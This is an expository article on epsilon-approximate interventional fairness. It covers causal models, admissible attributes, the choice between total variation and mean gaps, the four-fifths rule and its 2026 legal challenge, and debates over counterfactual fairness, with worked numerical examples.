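# Epsilon-Approximate Interventional Fairness: Bounding How Far Predictions May Shift When a Sensitive Attribute Is Set by Intervention

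## Interventional fairness and the causal ideas it rests on

A predictive model, such as one that scores job applicants or borrowers, satisfies interventional fairness if setting a sensitive attribute to one value for the whole population, and then to another, would leave the distribution of its predictions unchanged. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, whose influence on the predictions someone wants to limit. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term in work on repairing biased training data. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the condition to let the two distributions differ by at most a tolerance, epsilon.

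Salimi and colleagues recount a case that shows why a criterion of this kind is needed. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building a system to score job candidates from one to five, trained on ten years of the company's recruiting data. By 2015 the team had realised that the system favoured men. Amazon edited it to ignore gender but had no guarantee that the bias would not return in some other way, and abandoned the project in 2017. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs seldom removes the bias, because other inputs carry the same information. For example, postcodes predict race where housing is segregated, and words on a résumé can reveal gender.

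Comparing groups' outcomes is not a reliable test either. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants, and within departments the figures slightly favoured women. Whether this was discrimination depends on how sex, choice of department and admission affect one another, which admission rates alone do not show.

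### Causal models, and setting a variable as opposed to observing it

A structural causal model is a way of writing such effects down. It has three parts: the observed variables, a set of unobserved background variables, and one function for each observed variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and its own background term. Zuo and colleagues take the background terms to be independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. A very small model of this kind is enough to illustrate most of the theory:

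A = 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2
X = A + noise (normal, mean 0, variance 1)
Y = 0.2X + independent noise (mean 0)

A is the sensitive attribute. X might be an aptitude test score, and Y might be the later job performance an employer wants to predict.

The functions imply a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here the graph is A → X → Y. Such graphs contain no cycles, so they are usually called directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). The descendants of A are the variables it affects, directly or through other variables. Here they are X and Y. A variable is a non-descendant of A if no chain of arrows leads from A to it.

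An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the function for A with the constant a and leaves every other function unchanged. On the graph, this erases all arrows into A and keeps those out of it, which is how *CausalPre* (2025), a paper on preparing training data, defines the operation. The interventional distribution is the distribution of predictions across the population that the altered model generates. In the small model, do(A = 1) gives everybody X = 1 + noise, and do(A = 0) gives everybody X = noise.

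Observing A = a differs from setting it, because observation selects people who already have that value, along with whatever caused them to have it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which a third variable Z raises both A and Y, while A also raises Y. If every coefficient is 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the people observed with A = a have an average Y of 1.5a, whereas setting A to a for everybody gives an average of a. The extra 0.5a comes from Z, because people with a high A tend to have a high Z, which also raises Y directly.

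The two quantities can differ enough to hide a bias completely. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. The sensitive attribute is whether a teacher's class began the year at a high or a low level. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start high, and half are in poor ones, where 80% start low. The firing rates are as follows.

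| | Poor neighbourhood | Rich neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Class starts low | 1% | 25% |
| Class starts high | 2% | 6.75% |

Among teachers observed with low classes, four in five work in poor neighbourhoods, so their firing rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. The rate for teachers with high classes is also 5.8%, so the system appears to treat both groups equally. If an intervention gives every teacher a low class, half the teachers still work in each type of neighbourhood, and the firing rate becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13%. If every teacher is given a high class instead, the rate is 4.4%. This difference doesn't appear in the observed rates because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods had low classes.

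When nothing in the model affects A, setting A to a value gives the same distribution of predictions as observing that value. This is the case in the small model above, and researchers often make the same assumption about sex or race, treating them as having no causes among the recorded variables. The causal approach is then useful because it lets us hold other variables, such as admissible attributes, fixed correctly.

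An obvious objection is that nobody can assign people a sex or a race. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a randomised trial would measure the size of a causal effect directly, but that for such attributes a trial is often physically impossible or unethical. The intervention is therefore performed on a model, and a finding of fairness is only as reliable as the model's graph and functions. Loftus and colleagues concede that attempts to define causes and interventions tend to be circular. They respond by treating interventions as a primitive notion, as an axiomatic theory does with its basic terms, and by stating the assumptions openly so that others can criticise them.

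### Admissible attributes

Some influences of a sensitive attribute on a decision are acceptable. Zuo and colleagues give the example of a construction company that hires for physical strength. Gender affects strength and therefore who gets the job, but strength is a valid criterion for the work, so this influence need not count as discriminatory. Strength is then an admissible attribute, meaning a variable through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately influence the prediction. A candidate's hobbies may depend on gender just as much, but an employer would struggle to justify them as a criterion, so they would normally count as inadmissible.

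This classification cannot be derived from the data. Salimi and colleagues require the user to provide it as part of the problem statement, and reasonable users may disagree. In the Berkeley case, they label choice of department admissible. Loftus and colleagues quote the original study of those admissions, which said women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. A user judging the admissions offices may accept department as admissible, but one judging the whole path from school to doctorate may well refuse.

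### The exact condition

Write Ŷ for the prediction and W for the set of admissible attributes. In the form that Zuo and colleagues use, Ŷ is interventionally fair if

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(W = w)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(W = w))

for every prediction y, every pair of values a and a′, and every value w of the admissible attributes. Because the intervention holds W at w, A can no longer act through W. Any difference that remains between the two sides must have travelled by some other route, and the condition forbids it. The equality has to hold separately at each w, so an admissible attribute with ten levels means ten comparisons where there would otherwise be one. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this growth in the number of pairs makes the condition harder to achieve, even though admissible attributes can help accuracy.

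Comparing people who happen to have the same w is not a reliable substitute for intervening on W. Salimi and colleagues illustrate why with two imaginary colleges, where department is the admissible attribute.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| College I, department B | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| College I, total | 32 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
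| College II, department A | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| College II, department B | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 |
| College II, total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

College I admits applicants based on their hobbies, which in this example correspond exactly to gender. If an intervention sends every applicant to department A, the college admits 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The college violates the condition, even though its overall admission rates for men and women are equal.

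College II admits exactly the qualified applicants, who make up half of each sex. Admission rates within its departments still differ by sex, because gender and qualifications both affect where people apply: all ten men who applied to department A were qualified, but only 40 of the 50 women were. Comparing the actual applicants to department A therefore mixes the effect of the college's decisions with the effect of applicants' choices. If an intervention sent every applicant to department A, half the men and half the women would be admitted, so the condition holds. The interventional comparison distinguishes the two colleges, which both look fair by their overall admission rates and unfair by their rates within departments.

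Interventional fairness falls between two better-known conditions in the strength of the causal assumptions it needs. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group in the observed data, and makes no causal claim. Counterfactual fairness requires that each individual's prediction would have been the same had that person's A been different, which takes stronger assumptions about the causal model.

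### From total effect to direct effect

How strict the condition is depends on which attributes are admissible. If none are, the condition is P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′)), and the difference between the two sides is the total effect of A on the prediction, along all causal paths. If every attribute except A is admissible, the intervention also fixes all the other inputs, and the difference is the controlled direct effect, which is the change in the prediction when only A changes.

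In the small model, the best predictor fails at one of these extremes and passes at the other. The predictor of Y with the least squared error is 0.2X, and adding A would not improve it, since A affects Y only through X. Its predictions have mean 0 under do(A = 0) and mean 0.2 under do(A = 1), with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. With no admissible attributes, it therefore fails, and the shift in its mean is a full standard deviation. If X is admissible, the same predictor passes, because with X held at x it gives 0.2x whatever the value of A. Any other predictor that does not take A as an input would also pass, however closely its inputs track A. Declaring everything admissible thus reduces interventional fairness to a ban on using the sensitive attribute directly, which is roughly where Amazon's repair began.

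A can influence the prediction and still have a total effect of zero, because its influences can cancel. Loftus and colleagues show that in linear models, A's direct contribution to the prediction and its contribution through X must add up to zero for this to happen. The predictor 0.2(X − A) meets this condition in the small model. Setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises X by 1, so X − A is unchanged and both interventional distributions are the same. A still has a direct effect, because changing it from 0 to 1 with X held fixed lowers the prediction by 0.2.

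### One name, more than one condition

Papers use the term "interventional fairness" in different senses, and the cancelling predictor shows that the difference matters. Salimi and colleagues first define K-fairness, where K is any set of attributes that excludes the sensitive attribute and the outcome. A predictor is K-fair if, when an intervention holds K fixed at any values, its outcomes have the same distribution under every value of the sensitive attribute. They call a predictor "interventionally fair" only if it is K-fair for every such K.

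They justify the word "every" with another imaginary admissions process. Department A admits only qualified men, department B admits only qualified women, and applicants choose between the two at random. Half of each sex is qualified, so a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women get in, and the total effect of gender is zero. Holding department fixed reveals the unfairness that the total effect misses, since department A admits half of the men who apply and none of the women.

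Salimi and colleagues judge the resulting condition too restrictive for practice because it makes no allowance for admissible attributes. They instead use justifiable fairness, which requires K-fairness only for sets K that contain all the admissible attributes. A predictor is justifiably fair if every directed path in the causal graph from the sensitive attribute to the outcome passes through an admissible attribute.

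The condition that Zuo and colleagues call interventional fairness, and attribute to the 2019 paper, is K-fairness for a single set, the admissible attributes themselves. It is weaker than justifiable fairness, which also covers all the larger sets. For three predictors in the small model the verdicts are:

| Condition | Constant | 0.2X | 0.2(X − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, nothing admissible | fair | unfair | fair |
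| Zuo and colleagues, X admissible | fair | fair | unfair |
| Salimi and colleagues, interventional fairness | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Salimi and colleagues, justifiable fairness, X admissible | fair | fair | unfair |

Current papers still use different terms. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) uses the terms K-fairness and justifiable fairness, whereas *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* follows the later usage. The epsilon-approximate condition also follows the later usage and holds only the admissible set fixed.

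### Why exact equality is hard to meet

Zuo and colleagues show that a predictor meets the exact condition for interventional fairness if it uses only admissible attributes and non-descendants of A. Such a predictor must discard every inadmissible descendant of A, including any information the descendant carries about a person that is unrelated to A. In the small model, nothing is admissible, so the predictor must discard X, the only useful input. It then predicts the average of Y, 0.1, for everyone, and the employer gives every applicant the same score.

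Cancellation avoids this. The predictor 0.2(X − A) keeps X and still passes, so discarding descendants is sufficient but not necessary. But cancellation works only if the modeller knows how strongly A affects X. If the true effect were 1.1 instead of 1, a gap of 0.02 would remain. The predictor also gives two people with identical test scores different predictions because of their sex or race, which the law prohibits in some cases, as Loftus and colleagues observe.

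On real data, Salimi and colleagues found that dropping even one inadmissible attribute can reduce accuracy, and Zuo and colleagues report a notable decline in performance when a predictor ignores the descendants of A. In one of Zuo and colleagues' datasets, on loan repayment, the sensitive attribute is age and every other recorded attribute descends from it, so the safe route left them no admissible inputs for a predictor.

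## The definition with a tolerance, and which predictors it admits

The safe route to exact fairness throws away a lot of information, so Zuo and colleagues let the two sides of the exact condition differ a little. By their Definition 3.1, a predictor Ŷ is epsilon-approximate interventionally fair if, for every value w of the admissible attributes W,

|P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(W = w)) − P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(W = w))| ≤ ε for any a′ ≠ a.

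The left-hand side is the interventional gap, and the user chooses the tolerance epsilon (ε). Setting ε = 0 gives the exact condition, while setting ε = 1 admits every predictor, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Zuo and colleagues specify which predictions y the exact condition covers, but they do not do so for the inequality. It has to cover all of them, because otherwise a predictor could give the groups equal probabilities for one score, different probabilities for every other score, and still pass with ε = 0.

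### Every pair of values of A

A sensitive attribute with two values gives one pair to compare. With k values there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten age bands give 45. It is tempting to save work by comparing each group with a single reference group, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a lender would approve 50% of applicants if everybody had the reference value of A, 45% if everybody had a second value, and 55% if everybody had a third. The second and third rates are each within 0.05 of the reference, yet they differ from each other by 0.10. In general, if p₀ is the reference group's probability, then

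|p₁ − p₂| ≤ |p₁ − p₀| + |p₀ − p₂| ≤ 2ε,

and the lender's rates show that the gap can be as large as 2ε.

For yes/no predictions, the modeller can simply use the group with the highest positive rate as the reference. If every other rate is at most ε lower, no two rates differ by more than ε. With three or more possible predictions, one group may have the highest probability of a top score and another the highest probability of a middling one, so the modeller has to check every pair or keep each group within ε/2 of the reference.

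Comparing only neighbouring values is riskier still. If the approval rate falls by one percentage point with each year of age, every pair of neighbouring ages passes at ε = 0.05, but ages 25 and 60 differ by 35 points. In their experiment on loan repayment, Zuo and colleagues compare ages 23 and 30, the lower and upper quartiles of the data. A small gap between those two ages does not limit the gap between 23 and 60.

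### Every setting of the admissible attributes

As in the exact condition, each w counts separately, so a predictor fails if its gap exceeds the tolerance at any single setting. Averaging the gaps would be more lenient. Suppose department is admissible, and the gap is 0.30 in one of ten university departments and zero in the other nine. The average gap is 0.03, which is below the tolerance of 0.05, but the predictor still fails because the gap in one department is too large.

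Zuo and colleagues train their predictors with an objective that uses the gap at one chosen w. To cover several values of w, they suggest averaging the gap over them. A predictor can have a small average gap and still violate Definition 3.1.

### An absolute difference

Because the condition uses an absolute value, it treats a gap in favour of women the same as an equal gap in favour of men. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, doubt that this is sensible when the aim is to improve people's outcomes. They study how to distribute a policy, such as a subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with good transport links. In this example, there is money for only one of two people. The subsidy would raise expected income over ten years by $100,000 for a minority recipient and by $150,000 for a majority recipient, who would gain more because society discriminates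 against the minority.

Changing the recipient's group would change their expected income by $50,000, whichever person gets the subsidy. An absolute tolerance of $20,000 would therefore forbid giving the money to either person. Kusner and colleagues limit only how much people gain from belonging to their own group, so the same $20,000 limit rules out the majority recipient but allows the minority recipient.

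Their one-sided limit works because each comparison starts from the group a person actually belongs to. Definition 3.1 compares whole populations and takes each pair of values in both orders, so a one-sided limit there would be equivalent to the absolute one.

### From yes/no predictions to scores

For a yes/no prediction, the gap is the difference between the two positive rates. The gap for "no" is the same size because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. This number is also the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event.

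With more than two possible predictions, the two measures separate. Write p(y) and q(y) for the probabilities of prediction y under the two interventions. Whatever probability some predictions gain when the intervention changes, the others must lose, so the total variation distance is half the sum of all the pointwise differences:

total variation = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

If each of k differences is at most ε, the total variation can be as large as kε/2. Suppose a system scores applicants from 1 to 10. Under do(A = 1), each score from 6 to 10 has probability 0.125 and each score from 1 to 5 has probability 0.075. Under do(A = 0), these probabilities are swapped. The probability of each score differs by only 0.05 between the two interventions, but an employer who interviews everyone with a 6 or higher would interview 62.5% of applicants under one and 37.5% under the other, a gap of 0.25.

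A pointwise tolerance is even weaker on a finer scale. Suppose whole-number scores are spread evenly over 1 to 50 under do(A = 0) and over 51 to 100 under do(A = 1). The two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation is 1. But each score has probability 0.02 under one intervention and 0 under the other, so every pointwise difference is 0.02 and the predictor passes at ε = 0.05.

Every continuous score satisfies the literal definition, because each exact value has probability zero and so every difference is zero. Comparing probability densities at each point does not fix this, because a density depends on the unit of measurement. In the small model from the previous section, the two interventional densities of the predictor 0.2X differ by up to about 1.1. If the employer multiplies every performance figure by 100, so that 0.2 becomes 20 points, the largest difference drops to 0.011,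 and a predictor that failed at ε = 0.05 now passes.

Researchers therefore replace the pointwise comparison when predictions are continuous. Zuo and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel function to measure the distance between the two distributions from samples. For the loan data, where the outcome is default or no default, they use the difference between the two mean predictions. *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (Gao and Feng, 2021) also works with means. It considers an advertising platform that must choose among algorithms for predicting clicks, and it counts an algorithm as fair if changing the customers' sensitive attribute would change expected revenue by less than a tolerance.

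A mean difference is in the same units as the prediction, so a user can set the tolerance in dollars or in points on a performance scale. A total variation tolerance has no units and stays the same when the score is rescaled.

### What happens when someone applies a cut-off

The choice between these measures matters most when a score leads to a decision. Suppose everybody scores 0.49 under do(A = 0) and 0.51 under do(A = 1). The mean gap is only 0.02. But if the employer hires everyone who scores at least 0.50, it hires nobody under do(A = 0) and everybody under do(A = 1), so the gap in hiring rates is 1, the largest possible.

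The mean of a score between 0 and 1 equals the proportion of people who score above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The difference between two means therefore equals the average difference in selection rates over all cut-offs. In the example, the selection rates differ by 1 for cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51, which make up 2% of the range, and are equal elsewhere, so the average difference is 0.02.

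Positive and negative differences can also cancel in this average. If everybody scores 0.5 under do(A = 0), and under do(A = 1) half score 0.2 and half score 0.8, the mean is 0.5 in both cases. But a cut-off of 0.7 selects nobody under do(A = 0) and half the population under do(A = 1), while a cut-off of 0.4 selects everybody under do(A = 0) and half under do(A = 1).

If the total variation distance is at most ε, applying a cut-off to the score cannot produce a gap larger than ε. This is because "scoring at least 0.50" is an event, and total variation distance is by definition the largest difference in any event's probability. The same bound holds for bands, lotteries weighted by score, and any other rule that uses only the score. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean gap is also at most ε, because it is an average of the gaps at each possible cut-off. The guarantee no longer holds if the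 rule uses other information. For example, a recruiter who sets different cut-offs for men and women, or who combines the score with an interview, can introduce a gap that the score did not have.

The mean gap is sometimes a better measure than total variation. If an insurer charges premiums in proportion to a risk score, a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 raises everybody's premium by about 4%. The mean gap describes that accurately, whereas the total variation is 1, its maximum, which exaggerates the change. But hiring, lending and admissions usually end in a yes or a no, and for those a tolerance on the mean score gives little protection. In these cases it is better to measure the gap on the final decision, or to bound the total variation of the score if the cut-off is still unknown.

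The two readings are easy to confuse in Zuo and colleagues' loan experiment. If each prediction is 0 or 1, the difference between mean predictions is the gap in Definition 3.1. If the predictions are probabilities of default, it is the difference between mean scores, and the lender's approval rates could differ by much more.

### Predictors that pass at every tolerance

Zuo and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that a prediction is exactly interventionally fair if it is a function of admissible attributes and non-descendants of A. Their proof uses a rule of the do-calculus, a set of rules for manipulating interventional probabilities, but the result also follows directly from the structural functions.

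Applying do(W = w) first turns the admissible attributes into constants. This removes the arrows into W and adds none, so no variable becomes a descendant of A as a result. The model computes any non-descendant N of A from its direct causes and its own background term. None of those causes can be A or a descendant of A, because N would then be a descendant too, and the same holds for their causes in turn. N therefore depends only on background terms and the constants w. Setting A to a or to a′ changes neither, so each person has the same N under both interventions. A prediction computed from w and N is then also the same for each person, which makes its distribution the same.

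The converse is false, as the earlier predictor 0.2(X − A) shows. In the small model, |X − 0.5| also passes, without taking A as an input. Under do(A = 0), X − 0.5 is normal with mean −0.5, and under do(A = 1) it is normal with mean 0.5. These distributions are mirror images around zero, so |X − 0.5| has the same distribution in both cases.

Individual predictions change here. A person whose noise term is 1 gets 0.5 under do(A = 0) and 1.5 under do(A = 1). The proof of the lemma keeps every individual's prediction fixed, but the definition requires only that the population's distribution stay the same, so individual predictions can change if the changes balance out.

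### From a line of predictors to a band

Lemma 3.1 gives no help with predictors that have a small gap above zero. For these it is easier to work directly with the small model, where A adds 1 to X. With nothing admissible, take any predictor of the form

Ŷ = cX + gA + constant.

The prediction's mean is the constant under do(A = 0) and is higher by c + g under do(A = 1), where c is A's contribution through X and g is A's direct contribution. The mean gap is therefore |c + g|. The standard deviation is |c| under both interventions, so if the means are equal, the distributions are equal.

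Exact fairness requires g = −c. If we plot c on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical, the fair predictors form a line that slopes down through the origin. A tolerance of ε on the mean widens this line into the band −c − ε ≤ g ≤ −c + ε. The least-squares predictor, with c = 0.2 and g = 0, is in the band only if ε is at least 0.2.

The tolerance also allows modest errors in the causal model. At ε = 0.05, the predictor 0.2(X − A) still passes if A actually adds 1.1 to X.

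A tolerance on total variation admits a different set. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation differ most on the event that the prediction exceeds the midpoint between their means, and this gives

total variation = 2Φ(|c + g| / 2|c|) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. What counts is the size of the shift relative to the spread of the predictions. Several predictors illustrate the difference (added constants do not affect either measure).

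| Predictor | Mean gap | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2(X − A) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2X − 0.18A | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.2X − 0.15A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.05X | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.05A | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.2X | 0.20 | 0.38 |

At ε = 0.05, every predictor except the last passes on the mean, but only the first three pass on total variation. The predictor 0.05X is the least-squares predictor, 0.2X, with its coefficient cut to a quarter, which brings the mean gap within the tolerance. But it ranks applicants in the same order as 0.2X, so an employer who hires the top tenth would hire the same people with either.

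Shrinking a score does not reduce total variation, because the shift and the spread shrink together. At ε = 0.05, the total variation tolerance requires |c + g| to be at most about 0.125|c|. The predictors that meet this condition form a wedge around the line of exactly fair predictors, narrowing to a point at the origin. If an employer may not use A as an input, then g = 0, and the only predictor of this form that meets the condition is a constant.

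If X is declared admissible, it is held at x and only A's direct contribution can differ, so the mean gap is |g| and the band becomes −ε ≤ g ≤ ε, with no limit on c. This result depends on A's direct contribution being the same for everyone. If the predictor also includes a term 0.01XA, that term adds 0.01x to the prediction when A changes from 0 to 1. A normally distributed X has no upper limit, so no tolerance covers every x, and the user would have to state the range of test scores for which the condition should hold.

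When the intervention fixes every input, a deterministic predictor returns a single number for everybody. The total variation between its outputs under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) is then 0 if the two numbers are equal and 1 if they differ, so any tolerance below 1 amounts to the exact condition. The same is true of the literal Definition 3.1. A tolerance therefore loosens the condition on a controlled direct effect only if the user measures the effect by the mean or the predictor is randomized.

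### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Definition 3.1 limits a difference between probabilities, while the US four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical standard in discrimination practice, limits a ratio of selection rates. Under that rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of possible discrimination. A predictor can meet either limit and fail the other.

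| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio | Tolerance of 0.05 | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 0.04 | 0.33 | passes | fails |
| 20% and 25% | 0.05 | 0.80 | passes | passes |
| 78% and 90% | 0.12 | 0.87 | fails | passes |

If the highest rate is p, the four-fifths rule permits a difference of up to 0.2p, which equals 0.05 when p is 25%. The rule is stricter than a tolerance of 0.05 when p is below 25% and more lenient when p is above it, so no single ε can reproduce the rule.

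An additive tolerance is weak when positive decisions are rare. A firm that hires 4% of men and no women has a difference of 0.04, so it passes at ε = 0.05. A user who expects low rates needs a much smaller ε, or an additional limit on the ratio of the two rates.

Ratios are also flawed, because the verdict depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. Selection rates of 78% and 90% pass the four-fifths rule, but the corresponding rejection rates of 22% and 10% fail it, with a ratio of 0.45. Selection rates of 2% and 6% fail the rule, but the corresponding rejection rates of 98% and 94% pass it. The absolute difference between the two groups' rates is the same either way.

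### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Gao and Feng describe the rule as a guideline rather than a legal test, and cite work from 2015 that brought it into research on algorithmic fairness.

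The law behind it concerns disparate impact, meaning a practice that falls more heavily on one group even if the employer did not intend it to. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the employer required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to job performance.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that a disparate-impact claim now follows. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A ratio of selection rates is relevant only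 to the first step, so failing the four-fifths rule has never been enough to settle a case.

The same document, a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June 2026, describes the guidelines as "still in effect today" but concludes that they are unconstitutional. It argues that liability based on unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters passed the fire department's promotion exam at higher rates. The department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the candidates' race.

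This objection applies to more than the four-fifths figure. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Retraining a predictor to reduce a gap between races would seem to be such a change, whatever tolerance the employer chose and however it measured the gap.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Title VII is unchanged, and private and state-law claims remain possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith, in *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, expects some employers to want to cut back their four-fifths calculations and warns them that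 less federal scrutiny does not remove the legal risk.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. By early December 2026 there was no report that the rescission had taken effect, so the four-fifths rule remained in the federal regulations, even though the agency responsible for applying it had official advice that those regulations were unlawful.

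### Why neither law nor research supplies a value for epsilon

The four-fifths rule was not meant for interventional gaps, since it compares the selection rates of groups as they are, whereas Definition 3.1 compares the rates that would follow from interventions. In the teacher-firing example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the observed firing rates have a ratio of exactly 1, but the interventional rates differ by 0.086, which exceeds a tolerance of ε = 0.05. If the four-fifths rule is applied to the interventional rates, the result depends on which outcome is compared. The proportions of teachers who keep their jobs, 87% and 95.6%, pass, but the firing rates fail with a ratio of 0.34.

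The law also concerns a different cause, because a complainant has to show that the employer's practice produced the disparity. That means comparing the results with and without the practice. The interventional gap instead measures how predictions change when the sensitive attribute is changed and the predictor stays the same.

Research on causal fairness has no standard tolerance. Zuo and colleagues let the user set ε. Kusner and colleagues require only that their limit be greater than zero, and Gao and Feng call theirs "problem dependent", to be chosen based on the platform and on social and economic conditions.

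The choice of admissible attributes can matter more than the choice of ε. The nearest legal counterpart to an admissible attribute is a job-related requirement. However, an employer raises job-relatedness as a defence after someone has shown a disparity, whereas the gap excludes an admissible attribute from the start. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume aptitude tests to be job-related. If the employer in the small model likewise treats the test score as admissible, the mean gap of the predictor 0.2X falls from 0.2, four times a tolerance of 0.05, to zero.

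## What a small gap guarantees for groups and individuals

Without further assumptions, a predictor whose interventional gap is within the tolerance in Definition 3.1 can still treat existing groups differently, and its prediction for an individual can still depend on that person's sex or race.

### Groups as they are

If nothing in the causal model affects A and no attribute is admissible, the interventional gap equals the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' predictions in the observed data. In the Berkeley case, women's admission rate was 9.7 percentage points below men's. If sex has no causes in the model and department is inadmissible, the interventional gap is therefore 0.097, and anyone can compute it without drawing a causal graph.

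The two measures then also share a weakness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that demographic parity is vulnerable here to Simpson's paradox, where a difference in the totals can vanish or reverse within departments. The interventional gap has the same problem until the user declares department admissible, after which it no longer measures demographic parity.

The two measures can also differ when something causes A. Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and A equals 1 with probability 0.8 if Z = 1 and 0.2 if Z = 0. The predictor returns Z. Setting A changes nobody's Z, so the interventional gap is 0. But 80% of the people observed with A = 1 have Z = 1, compared with 20% of those observed with A = 0, so the parity gap is 0.6. In the earlier teacher-firing example, the parity gap was 0 and the interventional gap was 0.086. Users therefore can't infer anything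 about one measure from a small value of the other unless they know what causes A.

Whether a predictor that returns Z is fair depends on what Z stands for. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) allow predictors to use causes of A. They argue that if this seems wrong in a particular case, the user has probably left something off the list of sensitive attributes. Their example is a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race and should normally be on the list too. If Z is the mother's race and the user adds it, setting Z to 1 instead of 0 changes everybody's prediction, and the gap rises from 0 to 1. Loftus and colleagues take the same position, but they mention other researchers who count an association through a common cause as a separate, "spurious" form of discrimination.

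### The claim that counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals. Write U for the background variables and X for the observed attributes other than A. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every observed x and a, and every other value a′. Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction a person would have received if their A had been a′ and their background variables had stayed the same.

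Computing a counterfactual prediction takes three steps. Suppose that in the small model, where X = A + noise, an applicant has A = 0 and a test score X of 1.3. The first step infers the applicant's noise from these values, which gives 1.3. The second step sets A to 1, and the third recomputes everything that depends on A, which raises the score to 2.3. The predictor 0.2X rises from 0.26 to 0.46, so it is unfair to this applicant. The predictor 0.2(X − A) stays at 0.26.

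Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of A. The proof averages the equation above over everyone in a group. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its prediction as the background variable. Demographic parity makes this variable independent of A, and a predictor that returns it unchanged cannot change when A does.

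They also compared algorithms on law-school data. Two simple methods moved each person to the same position in the whole population that they held within their own group, with root mean squared errors of 0.919 and 0.921. A causal method from Kusner and colleagues, which inferred a hidden variable, also achieved demographic parity but had an error of 0.936. A model with no fairness constraint had an error of 0.881.

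In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) accepts the first proof for the basic case, where nothing causes A and the user forbids every path from A to the prediction. Silva rejects the converse because calling a prediction a background variable does not make it a cause of a person's test score.

Silva's counterexample carries over to the small model. Suppose each person has two noise terms, one that applies if A = 0 and another that applies if A = 1. Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.5. Every interventional distribution is the same as before, so 0.2(X − A) still satisfies demographic parity and has no interventional gap. But a given person's prediction now differs between the two interventions, by more than 0.05 for about 80% of people. No experiment can distinguish this model from the original one with a single noise term,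 because nobody can observe the same person under both values of A.

Silva's argument about the theorem is stronger. Rosenblatt and Witter let the modeller choose the causal model, so they show only that a predictor with demographic parity is counterfactually fair in some model, which need not be the true one. But their complaint does apply to interventional fairness, because when nothing causes A and no attribute is admissible, the interventional condition is equivalent to demographic parity, regardless of how the noise terms are correlated.

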